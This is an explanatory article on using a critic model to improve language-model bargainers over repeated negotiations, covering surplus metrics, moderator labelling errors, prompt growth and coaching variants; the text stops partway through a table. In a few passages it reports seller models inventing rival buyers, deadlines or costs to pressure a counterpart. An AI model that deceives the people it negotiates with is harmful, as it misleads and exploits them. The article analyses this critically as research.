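# Using an AI critic to improve language-model bargainers over repeated negotiations

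## What a critic loop is and what counts as a good bargain

A critic loop is a method for improving a language model's performance on a task by having another model read its attempts and advise it before it tries again. In bargaining, one model, the player, acts as buyer or seller and haggles with a second model, the opponent, until they agree on a price or give up. Another model, the critic, then reads the transcript and writes advice for the player. The player negotiates again from the start with that advice in its prompt, the text a model receives before it responds. The opponent gets no advice and keeps no memory of earlier negotiations.

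Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) set out this method in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, using models that haggled over a balloon. They called it in-context learning from AI feedback (ICL-AIF). Their broader interest was in whether models can improve each other with almost no human involvement. If they can, strong agents become easy to produce, and people may also have less oversight of how those agents got strong.

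Anyone who runs such a loop, or reads a claim that one works, will want to know which models improve, how they do it, and how many deals they lose as a result. The method matters because a seller can get a higher price in different ways. It can bargain more firmly, with a better opening offer, smaller concessions or a stricter stopping price. It can also pressure the buyer with claims that make refusing seem worse, such as a false deadline or an invented rival buyer. Both methods can lead to the same final price, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the transcripts.

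The question about lost deals needs some vocabulary first. A round is one complete negotiation, from opening offer to deal or breakdown, and a turn is one message within it. (Usage varies: some papers call a single exchange of offers a round.)

### Dividing ten dollars

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $10 for an item and a buyer would pay as much as $20. These limits are their reservation prices. Harvard Law School's *reservation price* entry describes it as a negotiator's walk-away point, and derives it from the best alternative the negotiator has if the talks fail. For example, a shopper who can get the same television elsewhere for $900 should not pay this shop $950. A language model in an experiment usually has no such alternative, so its reservation price, if it has one, comes from its instructions. If a seller model mentions another interested buyer, it has made that buyer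 up unless the instructions supplied one.

The surplus is the gap between the two reservation prices, $10 in the example. A deal at $16 gives the seller $6 of it and the buyer $4. Each dollar added to the price moves a dollar from the buyer to the seller, so the two have opposite interests on price, but both get nothing if they fail to reach a deal.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) formally define each side's share of the surplus in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. If s is the seller's reservation price, b is the buyer's and p is the agreed price, the seller's share is (p − s)/(b − s) and the buyer's is (b − p)/(b − s). At $16, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. A seller who agrees to $8, or a buyer who agrees to $23, does worse than by walking away, and Bergemann and colleagues count such a deal as a failure of basic rationality.

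Holding firm is risky because neither side knows the other's reservation price. A seller holding out for $19 cannot tell a bluffing buyer whose limit is $20 from an honest one whose limit is $18. The seller would get nearly the whole surplus from the first buyer, but would get nothing from the second because there would be no deal.

Three measures cover a set of many rounds:

- The deal rate is the share of rounds that end in agreement.
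- The deal price is the average price over the rounds that ended in agreement, leaving out the breakdowns.
- The gain per round is a side's average share of the surplus over all rounds, with each breakdown counted as zero.

When the reservation prices are the same in every round, the seller's gain per round is the deal rate multiplied by (deal price − s)/(b − s). If they vary, one has to calculate the share for each round and then average. The example below applies the formula to an imaginary seller before advice and in two possible outcomes after it, with reservation prices of $10 and $20 throughout.

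| | Deal rate | Deal price | Seller's gain per round | Buyer's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 95% | $15 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| After advice, most deals survive | 85% | $16 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| After advice, many deals fail | 70% | $16 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

In the last row the seller is worse off than before, even though the deal price is the same in both futures. The seller breaks even at a deal rate of about 79%. Below that, the extra dollar per deal does not make up for the rounds that end without a deal. As long as every deal falls between the reservation prices, the two sides' gains per round add up to the deal rate, so a falling deal rate means less surplus for the pair to share, whatever the price.

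A more serious problem with the deal price is that it can rise without any buyer paying more. Suppose half of a seller's rounds close at $12 and half at $18, for a deal price of $15. The seller then gets tougher, and every $12 round breaks down while the $18 rounds still close at $18. The deal price rises to $18 because the average no longer includes the $12 deals, but the seller's gain per round falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

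A high deal rate isn't always good. If the seller needs $20 and the buyer can pay only $10, no price suits both, so the right outcome is no deal. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately built roughly 35% of their scenarios this way. A test in which every round has a surplus to divide can show whether a player closes too few deals, but not whether it would also close deals it should refuse.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) counts more than money in a good bargain. It scores a buyer on its share of the surplus, how far it moved the seller down from the opening ask, and how closely the item it bought resembles the item it wanted. The weights of the three parts were fitted to the choices of people who compared pairs of negotiations. Scoring the item seems right when there are several products to choose from, since a buyer who wanted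 a drone is poorly served by a camera, even a cheap one. It adds little when there is only one item. The score for moving the seller down is harder to rely on because it depends on the opening ask. In the $16 deal again, if the seller opened at $20, the buyer has closed $4 of the $10 between the ask and the seller's cost, a score of 0.4. If the seller opened at $30, the same deal scores 0.7, though the buyer is no better off. For a single item with only the price at stake, the gain per round is the safer measure.

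### Advice in the prompt, rewards in the weights

A language model's output depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers fixed by training, and on the text in front of it. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the text alone. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will supply the French without any further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, did much to popularise the term. It contrasts in-context learning with fine-tuning, which updates the weights on a dataset that typically holds thousands of examples or more.

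"Learning" may not be the right word. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a model learns a new skill from its prompt or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans toward recognition and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from earlier training. That reading is at least plausible for bargaining. Opening high and conceding slowly is common advice in negotiation books, so a critic that suggests it may be reminding the player of a familiar tactic more than teaching it.

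In ICL-AIF, the prompt for a new round contains the player's earlier negotiations and the critic's comments on them. These serve as examples, showing how a negotiation went, what the critic suggested, and how the next one went. Later papers do not always describe this accurately. Bergemann and colleagues summarise the method as a critic that selects strong transcripts to serve as examples, but in Fu and colleagues' own account, the critic writes suggestions and does not select transcripts. The difference matters when comparing a new method with the original.

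The improvement depends on having the critic's advice in the conversation, so the same model bargains as it did before when it starts a new conversation without that advice. But a person can read the advice, remove a suggestion that looks dishonest, or copy all of it into a different model's prompt, all of which would be harder if the improvement were stored in the model's weights.

The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a numerical score, the reward, changes the weights. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, did this for negotiation some years before large language models were available for it, and their version is simple enough to follow by hand. Two small networks talked about how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each item had a private value to each side, all the items together were worth 10 points to each, and failure to agree was worth 0.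 After a dialogue, the training procedure compared the learner's score r with its running average μ. If the score was above average, the procedure made every word that the learner had said more likely in future, and if below, less likely. The push on the word at position t in a dialogue of length T was

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ), with γ = 0.95,

so words near the end got more of the credit. Say the learner scores 8 against an average of 5. Its last word gets a push of 3, and a word twenty places earlier gets a push of about 1.1. An inspired counter-offer and a pointless "hello" in the same position would get the same push. The procedure can only sort them out over many dialogues, as the counter-offer keeps turning up in good ones and the greeting turns up everywhere.

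Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that the standard reward gives about one bit of information per attempt (good or bad), while a written comment can locate the error and propose a fix. A price carries somewhat more than one bit, but it still comes with no explanation. After a single round, a critic can write something like "You dropped from $20 to $18 before the buyer had moved at all."

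A critic's feedback can also be wrong. A reward is at least a crude measurement, while a critic's explanation of why a round went badly is a guess from one transcript or a few, and the buyer may have been about to give in anyway. In ICL-AIF, the player takes the advice into the next round whether or not it is any good. A newer method, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), also leaves the weights alone and has a model revise prompts after reading what went wrong, but it first tries each revised prompt on a small batch of tasks and keeps it only if the score goes up.

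Fu and colleagues worked in the prompt because reinforcement learning on large models was too expensive and many researchers could not access the underlying models. They also thought their conclusions were fairly likely to hold for fine-tuned models, because some theoretical work had closely tied in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. The cost argument is hard to dispute, but the argument about fine-tuned models now looks shakier. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models generalise differently depending on whether they receive the same information in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish a model that does better while the feedback is in its context from one that has absorbed the feedback and does better without it. The original critic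 loop aims only at the first kind of improvement.

### Where the idea came from

Fu and colleagues name AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a strong inspiration. It started with random moves and used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how the program plays against itself and uses the games to update its neural network so that it better predicts moves and winners. The stronger network then plays the next games. A critic loop resembles this cycle, but less closely than the word "self-play" in Fu and colleagues' title suggests. AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved at the same pace as the program, whereas only one side improves in the critic loop. Go also has no equivalent of a negotiation that ends without a deal, since every game produces a result.

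In that respect, the negotiating networks of Lewis and colleagues are a closer precedent, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Lewis and colleagues first trained their networks to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then let one network learn from its scores while the other stayed fixed. They kept the partner fixed because the pair drifted away from human language when both networks updated. They also reported scores both over all dialogues, counting a failure to agree as zero, and over only the dialogues that ended in agreement. These two measures differ in the same way as gain per round and deal price.

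The critic came from a different line of work. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model criticises its own answers against a short list of written principles and rewrites them, and the rewritten answers become training data. Later, a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgements train a scoring model whose scores serve as the reward. Fu and colleagues contrast their written feedback with this kind of score. That contrast holds for the later stage, but the earlier one already used written criticism. The firmer difference is that Constitutional AI changes the model's weights and the critic loop doesn't.

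*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no training. A single model drafts, comments on its draft and revises, for up to four cycles, with all the earlier drafts and comments still in the prompt. The comments are meant to be specific, pointing to a particular phrase, and actionable, naming a concrete change. A negotiator cannot revise a finished negotiation, so it has to apply the advice in a new one, where the other side may respond differently from the first message on. *Reflexion* (2023) is closer to that situation because it turns the score of one attempt into a written summary that the agent has in its context for the next attempt.

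Fu and colleagues stress that, unlike AlphaGo Zero, their method mixes competition and cooperation, with an opponent that competes with the player and a critic that cooperates with it. The critic's usefulness still depends on the goal it works toward. Fu and colleagues asked it for suggestions that would get the player a more favourable price in the next game, but gave it no guidance on how much risk of a breakdown a better price is worth.

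## Setting up the bargaining game and the referee

In Fu and colleagues' game, two models bargain over a balloon. The seller always opens by calling it a good balloon and asking for $20, and the buyer always responds by asking whether the seller would consider $10. After that, the models generate their replies freely, based on the whole conversation so far. Fu and colleagues scripted the opening lines because prices in their early trials varied too widely to compare. With the script, a deal should fall between $10 and $20. They say their results also hold for other items.

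Nothing enforces that range. One seller, a Cohere model, turned down $10 and then agreed to $8. The script also prevents sellers from opening above $20 and buyers from opening below $10, so a player cannot make a bolder first offer even if the critic recommends one.

The opponent is always gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that ranked mid-field in May 2023, and it starts fresh each round. The critic runs on the same model as its player, so a GPT-4 seller gets its advice from GPT-4. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can improve itself, but a poor result could mean either that the advice was bad or that the player couldn't use it. One way to find out which is to give every player the same critic.

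Fu and colleagues ran the game 500 times to measure the effect of one piece of advice, and ran 200 series of five rounds to see whether the gains continued. At the time, 500 rounds cost about $120 with GPT-4 and $10 with gpt-3.5-turbo.

### The moderator and its mistakes

The models haggle in ordinary English, so the game needs a way to detect when they have finished. Fu and colleagues used a separate gpt-3.5-turbo as a moderator to label the conversation as ongoing, a deal or no deal. The moderator reads the last four exchanges and some labelled examples.

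The moderator recognised deals better than breakdowns. This is unsurprising, since an agreement usually includes a price and a thank-you, while a final refusal can look just like a bluff. In a sample round that Fu and colleagues print, the seller says $18 is its lowest price and then sells for $16. A moderator that treated the $18 as final would have stopped the round too early.

To improve the moderator, Fu and colleagues ran the game repeatedly, identified the moderator's mistakes by hand, and added those examples to its prompt with the correct labels. They stopped when manual inspection showed about 90% accuracy. This was the only prompt they tuned, and they recommend the technique for other classification tasks. They do not say whether they measured accuracy on new transcripts, or how it differed between deals and breakdowns.

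That division matters a good deal. Suppose a moderator catches every deal but mistakes half of the breakdowns for deals, and the program then records the seller's last ask, say $19, as the price. Suppose also that the critic's advice does nothing except cause more breakdowns, so that the real deals still average $16. With reservation prices of $10 and $20, the results would look like this:

| | Deal rate, true | Deal rate, recorded | Deal price, true | Deal price, recorded | Seller's gain per round, true | Seller's gain per round, recorded |
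|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 80% | 90% | $16 | $16.33 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| After advice | 60% | 80% | $16 | $16.75 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The seller has lost a quarter of its gain, but the record shows a higher price and only a small loss. The moderator's accuracy also drops from 90% to 80% without any change in the moderator, because it only makes mistakes on breakdowns and there are now twice as many. So a builder who checks the moderator on rounds played before advice may trust it too much afterwards. (If the program recorded the buyer's last bid instead, the same mistakes would pull the price down.)

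The effect on the balloon results is hard to estimate. If the moderator recorded most of the breakdowns it missed as deals, more deals were lost than reported. But it may have labelled some of them as ongoing. The label decides whether the round continues, so in those cases the models kept talking after one of them had refused for good, and perhaps reached a deal.

Mistakes can also add up within a round. If the 90% refers to single judgements and a round needs six of them, the moderator would get all six right only 53% of the time, assuming independent errors. The true figure is probably higher, since most of the judgements are made while the players are still haggling, when the answer is obvious.

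### What if nobody knows what the balloon is worth?

Fu and colleagues say their instructions give the rules of the game and a goal of selling at a higher price or buying at a lower one. They mention no reservation price for either side and no penalty for failing to agree. The front page of the code repository, *GPT-Bargaining* (Fu, 2023), doesn't mention these either, but the repository keeps the prompts in a folder called lib_prompt. Anyone who reuses the code should read that folder first, because even one line about what the balloon cost the seller would change what the results mean.

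If the prompts contain no such line, the game has no defined surplus. One can assume that the scripted $10 and $20 are reservation prices, but the seller's share of the surplus depends heavily on that assumption. A seller who gets $12 has won 0.2 of the surplus if its reservation price is $10, but 0.6 if it has no use for the balloon and would take anything above zero.

Without a stated cost, there is also no way to judge whether a failed negotiation was a mistake. A seller that refuses $15 and makes no sale has done badly if the balloon cost it $10, but well if the balloon cost it $17. A model told only to get a high price can't distinguish these cases, and neither can the person scoring it.

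Some of what the models say also becomes impossible to check. In the sample round after advice, the seller turns down $15, saying it would not cover its costs. A reader could check this against a cost given in the prompt, but if the prompt gives none, the seller made the cost up.

### Private limits and tagged offers

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) provides specific values for a buyer-seller game on its platform, NegotiationArena. The object cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency to make, and the buyer is willing to pay up to 60. Neither sees the other's figure, but the experimenter knows that any price between 40 and 60 divides a surplus of 20. The buyer has 100 units to spend. The seller opens at a price of its choosing, and the game ends when one side accepts or after ten turns.

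Bianchi and colleagues also used a program instead of a language model as moderator. Each model has to put its message, proposed trade and answer in separate tags, and the program ends the game when "ACCEPT" appears in the answer tag. The model can reason in another tag, which the program removes before passing the message on. This makes it clear when a deal has been reached, but the models must keep to the format. Some games ended early because a model used the wrong tags, and Llama2-70B was left out because it had trouble following the instructions.

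A model may not properly use the reservation price it is given. In about 20% of its buyer-seller games, GPT-3.5 appeared to treat the production cost of 40 as the price it was supposed to get. Bianchi and colleagues also reversed the numbers, so that the seller valued the object at 60 and the buyer valued it at 40. No deal could suit both, but the models still traded at prices above the buyer's limit. The buyer had 100 units to spend, and the program didn't stop it from overpaying.

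### Offers apart from talk

Bergemann and colleagues went further in separating offers from talk. They describe a "measurement problem" in free dialogue, where a price in a message may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. For example, a buyer may mention that another shop sells a similar balloon for $14 without offering to pay $14. In their environment, models call separate functions to make offers, accept or reject them, send messages and quit. A program can then calculate the deal rate, each side's payoff and the size of every concession without interpreting the messages.

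The function for quitting also fixes a weakness of the balloon game, where the moderator has to interpret a refusal to decide whether the talks have broken down. Here, a model breaks off the talks by calling the function. A negotiation that reaches the limit of ten exchanges also ends without a deal.

The items come from 2,332 Craigslist and Amazon listings, and the program draws the reservation prices at random around each item's price history. A seller's reservation price, for example, falls between 60% and 90% of the item's historical low. The prompt gives the model its reservation price and instructs it to calculate its payoff before deciding on an offer. The program still lets a model accept a losing deal so that evaluators can count how often this happens. When no profitable deal was possible, sellers took a losing one in at most 2.3% of negotiations, on average over opponents. This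 rate is far lower than in the reversed NegotiationArena game, but the models were newer and the prompt was stricter, so it is unclear which difference explains the improvement.

This environment's standard prompt already includes expert advice on opening high and making progressively smaller concessions. A player that starts with that advice has less to learn from a critic, so a small improvement would be only weak evidence against the method. It would be better to remove the strategy advice, but keep the rules, before running a critic loop.

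### An opponent with known rules

In both designs the opponent is still a language model, and nobody knows exactly why it accepts one offer and refuses another. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a program. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the opponent has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The player has to guess these from the opponent's behaviour, but the evaluator knows them and the rules the opponent follows.

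Those rules are quite simple. The opponent never accepts an offer beyond its reservation price. Within it, the chance of acceptance rises as the offer improves and the deadline approaches. If the opponent makes a counter-offer instead, it moves part of the way from its last price toward its reservation price:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation price) + a little random noise.

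If λ is 0.25, a selling opponent with a reservation price of $10 that last asked $18 would ask about $16 next. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ. A language model then puts the move into words but does not set the price.

Because the evaluator knows the rules, Zhang and colleagues could compute how well a near-ideal player would do and compare real models with it. They could also separate the effects of the opponent's words from those of its prices. All 13 models they tested won less of the surplus when the opponent's wording gave honest clues to its stance than when it gave few such clues, although for four of them the difference could have been due to chance.

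Their main result is that the deal rate is a poor measure of negotiating skill. Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in at least 95% of the rounds where one was possible, so the deal rate can't distinguish a good bargainer from one that concedes too easily. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9%, but gained 0.522 per round, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a deal rate of 99.3% and gained 0.694. A trivial program that always gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price matched Doubao's deal rate but gained only 0.387.

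This clarity makes the game less realistic. The opponent's decisions depend on offers, time, its hidden traits and the pace of the player's concessions, so an invented rival buyer or a threat should have no effect on it. That makes it a poor stand-in for a person, but it could still be very useful for a critic loop, because a player that improves against it must have done so through its prices.

### What to fix before the first round

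A builder should start with the reservation prices and the payoffs that depend on them. The prompt in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) is a good example. It tells the seller its cost and states that a sale at price p is worth p minus that cost, and it tells the buyer its value and that a purchase is worth that value minus p. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in language, also gives the seller an outside option. Its instructions tell a seller whose product is worth at least $8,000 to it that it can stop at any time and sell to another buyer for $8,000. The seller then knows how much it will get if the negotiation fails, and it is telling the truth if it mentions another buyer.

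The reservation prices should change from round to round. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) draws new ones for every trial, and this matters even more in a critic loop because the player and critic remember earlier rounds. If the buyer's limit is always $60, the critic may work that out and tell the player to hold out for $59. The player would then get a higher price without having learned how to bargain.

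A good test includes some rounds with no surplus, where the usual formula for the surplus share fails. If the seller's minimum is $20 and the buyer's maximum is $10, but they settle on $15, the formula gives each side a share of 0.5 even though each has lost $5. It is safer to compute shares only where there is a surplus and to report losing deals separately, in dollars. The builder also has to decide whether to tell the players that a profitable deal exists, as one version of the prompt in *Who Should Know What?* does. A seller who knows this can hold out with less fear that the buyer can't pay.

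Offers and acceptances need a fixed form. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the buyer can accept only by copying the seller's last offer exactly, which prevents it from agreeing to a price nobody proposed. A builder who prefers free conversation should have a person label a sample of rounds from before and after the critic's advice, and report the moderator's errors on deals and breakdowns separately.

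The setup also needs a rule for rounds that end in neither way. The sample command in Fu's repository sets n_round to 10, which is probably a cap on the length of a negotiation. The moderator's label for a round that hits such a cap is still "ongoing". Leaving such rounds out would raise the deal rate, so they should count as breakdowns. Rounds that fail because of a formatting error should be counted separately.

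In 100 NegotiationArena games with varying costs, Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.716 between the seller's first price and the final one. Part of that correlation may come from the costs, since a seller with a higher cost has reason to open and close higher. Even so, scripting the first offer probably removes one of the most useful things a critic could change. If the players choose their own openings, each side should go first in half of the rounds, so that an advantage from going first isn't mistaken for skill.

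The opponent should be the same model version throughout. Fu and colleagues put dates beside some model names because the companies kept updating the models. If the opponent changes halfway through an experiment, the prices before and after advice come from two different buyers.

Finally, the builder needs enough rounds to detect the effect of advice. With 200 rounds and a true deal rate of 80%, chance can move the recorded rate by about 5.5 points in either direction, so a drop to 76% might be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same 1,800 scenarios, with the same hidden values and random draws. Reusing scenarios this way before and after advice removes some of the noise, provided the player hasn't already seen them in its transcripts.

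## How the critic advises and how the player uses the advice

With the game and the moderator in place, the critic loop itself takes only a few steps. Fu and colleagues run it like this:

1. The player and the opponent negotiate until the moderator labels the conversation a deal or a breakdown.
2. The program sends the critic the transcripts of all the player's rounds so far, along with all the advice the player has already received.
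3. The critic writes three suggestions for getting a better price in the next round.
4. The program passes the suggestions to the player, and the player acknowledges them.
5. The program clears the opponent's history.
6. The two negotiate again, with the player's old rounds and advice still in its prompt. The program then goes back to step 2.

The critic also reads failed negotiations, so it can warn a player that pushed too hard. No step checks whether the player followed the advice. Fu and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, apart from formatting. The sample command in Fu's code sets the seller's model and the critic's model separately, so pairing a weak seller with a strong critic should require changing only one setting.

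### What builds up in the prompt

By the fifth round, the player's prompt contains four old transcripts, twelve suggestions and four acknowledgements. The critic's prompt grows in much the same way.

This makes later rounds more expensive, since a program usually has to send a model the whole conversation again for every new message. Suppose the player writes n messages per round and each finished transcript is T words long. In the first round, about half of the transcript exists when the player writes an average message, so the player reads about nT/2 words in total. In round k it also rereads k − 1 old transcripts before each message, so the total for that round is

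nT × (k − ½).

Over K rounds, the player's reading adds up to nTK²/2, which is K² times the reading in the first round. Five rounds therefore require about 25 times as much reading as one. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the instructions and the advice, and it assumes that messages stay the same length, whereas Fu and colleagues found that replies from GPT-4 and Claude got longer as the rounds went on.

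Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, put ICL-AIF's total prompt length lower, at (N + 1) × L, where L is the prompt length for one ordinary conversation and N is 5 by default. That is six times as much as plain prompting, but only if all six conversations need the same amount of prompt text. If the player rereads its old rounds, the sixth needs far more than the first, and the player's total is closer to 36 times. The difference hardly matters when bargaining over a balloon, as each transcript in Fu and colleagues' printed example is under 200 words, but it could matter a lot in a long contract negotiation.

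Deng and colleagues mainly object that the player has to practise again for every new case, which they call impractical. A buyer that wants a bicycle today and a sofa tomorrow would need separate practice rounds for each. The procedure doesn't strictly require this, since anyone can paste the bicycle advice into the sofa prompt, but the advice may not fit.

### From $16 to $17

Fu and colleagues give one full example, in which the seller and its critic both run on claude-instant-v1.0, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. Before any advice, the seller says very little. It calls $10 too low and $15 not enough, names $18 as its lowest price, and then accepts $16. The critic reads this and makes three suggestions, which the table below matches to the seller's next round.

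| The critic's suggestion | What the seller did in the next round |
|---|---|
| Talk about the balloon's qualities and how rare it is, not just the price | Turned down $10 by praising the balloon's "high quality latex" and expert craftsmanship, and called it one of a kind |
| Build rapport, so that the buyer feels it is getting a good deal from a seller it can trust | Offered $17 as a special price for a valued customer, available that day |
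| Be willing to walk away, and mention other interested buyers | Refused $15 and said it had to charge at least $17, but did not mention other buyers |

The buyer then paid $17. The seller's wording clearly follows the advice about quality and rapport, but the extra dollar is harder to trace to any suggestion. In the first round, the seller came down from $20 to $18 and then to $16, while in the second it came down from $20 to $17 and stayed there. Its stated minimum was a dollar lower after the advice, but this time the seller held to it. None of the suggestions was to hold to a stated minimum, although being willing to walk away comes close.

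The buyer said in the first round that $16 was the most it could pay, but in the second, with its memory cleared, it paid $17, so $16 was not its real limit. The models also choose their words partly at random, so the same seller might have got $17 on a second try without advice. The example shows how advice turns into dialogue, but only averages over many rounds can show whether the advice raises the price.

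The seller's acknowledgement may itself affect the next round. In it, the seller promises to try for a price "higher than $16.0", the price from the previous round. The decimal looks like something a program filled in, so at least part of the message is probably a template. Either way, the seller starts the next round with a target in its prompt that did not come from the critic's suggestions. That target could lead the seller to refuse $15 even if the advice about latex and rapport had no effect.

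Fu and colleagues report no test in which the seller replays the game with the target but without the advice. They did compare the critic with three tips drawn at random from a list of ten they had written, and the random tips raised sellers' prices by about as much. Perhaps general bargaining advice, not based on the seller's transcript, is enough for this game, or perhaps the target causes much of the increase in both cases. A builder can find out by running two extra versions, one with the old transcript and the target but no advice, and one with the advice but no target.

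If every acknowledgement includes the target, the target rises with every success. A seller that gets $17 must next try for more than $17, which leaves it less room below the scripted opening price of $20. Fu and colleagues note that each improved price becomes the baseline for the next round, which makes further improvement harder. The rising target could also lead a seller to reject a price it should have accepted. The builder also has to decide what target to set after a negotiation breaks down, when there is no previous price to beat. The simplest choice is probably to leave the target out and let the critic comment on what went wrong.

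### Flinching, silence, splitting the difference and anchoring

Fu and colleagues also show four tactics that critics suggested and GPT-4 players tried, two of them for sellers. One is anchoring, which means using an early number to influence how the other side judges later ones. The critic advised the seller to emphasise a high starting price and then offer a slightly lower one. The script fixed the opening price at $20, so the seller instead said the balloon was worth $25 and offered it for $20, which made the usual asking price sound like a discount.

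Splitting the difference means proposing a price halfway between two offers that are already close. With the buyer at $15 and the seller at $18, the seller proposed to split the difference at $16.75. The midpoint is $16.50, so the seller's price was 25 cents too high, which may have been a deliberate tactic or an arithmetic error.

The other two suggestions are for buyers. One is to flinch, which means reacting to an offer with visible surprise or disappointment. The GPT-4 buyer replied that the price was higher than expected, then added that another store had a similar balloon for $14 and requested a price match. The competing price probably puts more pressure on the seller than the surprise does, but the suggestion as printed includes only the surprise.

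Of the four, silence makes the least sense in a text game. The critic told the buyer to pause for longer before responding to an offer, so the buyer wrote "\*pause\*" and then agreed to pay $13. A long silence may make a person uncomfortable enough to concede, but a language model receives the pause and the acceptance in the same message, so the pause creates no pressure. The critic seems to have repeated advice meant for people without adapting it to writing.

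Much of this advice is about what to say and leaves the player to work out the numbers. A builder could ask the critic for more specific advice, such as one suggestion each on the opening offer, the size of concessions and when to stop. That would also make it easier to check whether the player followed the advice, because a program can compare offers with a suggested price but can't easily measure rapport.

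### A coach that advises before each reply

Some later work uses the name ICL-AIF for a different procedure. *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this version as a baseline and prints its prompts in the appendix. Before each of the buyer's replies, a model acting as a coach reads the conversation so far and gives three suggestions, each one short sentence. The buyer then receives the item description, its target price, the conversation and the suggestions, and is told that it must use the advice to decide its next move. It writes one or two sentences, the seller answers, and the process repeats for up to eight exchanges. A second set of prompts does the same for a model that is trying to persuade someone to give to charity.

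Yang and colleagues say they follow Fu and colleagues' framework and describe the coach's feedback as examples in the player's prompt. But the printed prompts have no place for an earlier negotiation or advice from one. The buyer never replays a negotiation and keeps nothing for the next one.

A coach and a critic can correct different mistakes. If a buyer has offered $12 and is about to jump to $18, a coach can suggest $13 before the buyer sends its message, while a critic could point out the mistake only after the round. But a coach never finds out how the negotiation ended, so only a critic that reads finished rounds could notice that a seller who called $18 its lowest price went on to accept $16.

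These prompts also give the buyer's target price to the buyer but not to the coach. Unless the buyer mentions the target in the conversation, the coach can't tell whether the seller's latest offer is good enough, so it may tell the buyer to keep pushing when it should accept. Adding the target to the coach's prompt would be an easy fix.

A coach uses less computation than a series of practice rounds. It adds one model call per reply, so the player's side processes roughly twice as much input. It can also help in a one-time negotiation, where the other side won't agree to start again.

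Deng and colleagues draw the same distinction among earlier methods. They class ICL-AIF as feedback on a whole dialogue, in contrast to methods such as Ask-an-Expert that plan one reply at a time. Yang and colleagues' coach belongs with the second group, despite its name. Its scores, good or poor, are therefore little evidence of whether a player can learn across rounds. Anyone reading a result for "ICL-AIF" should check whether the opponent restarts and whether the player carries its old rounds and advice into the next negotiation.

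Yang and colleagues' own method produces advice that can be used for more than one reply. A model judges each of the buyer's messages in human negotiations as better, worse or neutral, partly from how the seller responded. It makes each judgement five times and takes the majority, then writes a rule and the situation in which it applies. For example, if the seller is firm on price, the buyer should offer something in return, such as immediate pickup, and avoid repeating a low offer with nothing new. In a live negotiation, the program finds the five stored rules that best match the seller's latest message and has a model turn them into a suggestion. A critic could write its advice in this form too, so that a seller advised to "be willing to walk away" would also know when to do it.

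### A scoring formula in place of a critic

Oh and colleagues call their method ICL-MF, short for in-context learning with MERIT feedback. MERIT is their three-part score for buyers. The buyer's prompt includes the formula for the score and an instruction to maximize it, and no second model acts as critic.

The three parts are:

- Consumer surplus: CS = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)
- Negotiation power: NP = (asking price − price) / (asking price − cost)
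- Acquisition ratio: AR = (a · d) / (|a| |d|)

Here "price" is the agreed price, "cost" is what the item cost the seller, and the asking price is the seller's first offer. In the acquisition ratio, a and d are embeddings of the item the buyer acquired and the item it desired. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the ratio is close to 1 when two meanings are similar. For a buyer who wants a DSLR camera, a DSLR scores 1, an ordinary digital camera 0.78 and an action camera 0.59. The full score is

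MERIT = 1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049 × AR.

The weights come from people's choices between pairs of negotiations. Oh and colleagues assumed that the chance of someone preferring negotiation 1 to negotiation 2 is 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D is the weighted difference between their scores, and fitted the weights to those choices. They then rescaled the weights to add up to 3, which keeps negotiations in the same order, but the rescaled scores no longer give the original probabilities.

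Suppose that a buyer has a budget of $500 for a camera, the seller asks for $550, and the buyer estimates that the camera cost the seller $400. For a deal at $450:

- CS = (500 − 450) / (500 − 400) = 0.50
- NP = (550 − 450) / (550 − 400) = 0.67
- AR = 1, because this is the camera it wanted

The total is about 2.20 out of a possible 3. The CS figure is the buyer's share of the surplus, provided that its estimate of the seller's cost is right. In a real negotiation it can't check this, and the estimate makes a big difference to how good the same deal looks:

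| Seller's cost, as the buyer estimates it | CS at $450 | NP at $450 | MERIT at $450 | Price needed for a MERIT of 2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.20 | $450 |
| $350 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.88 | $422 |
| $300 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.71 | $393 |

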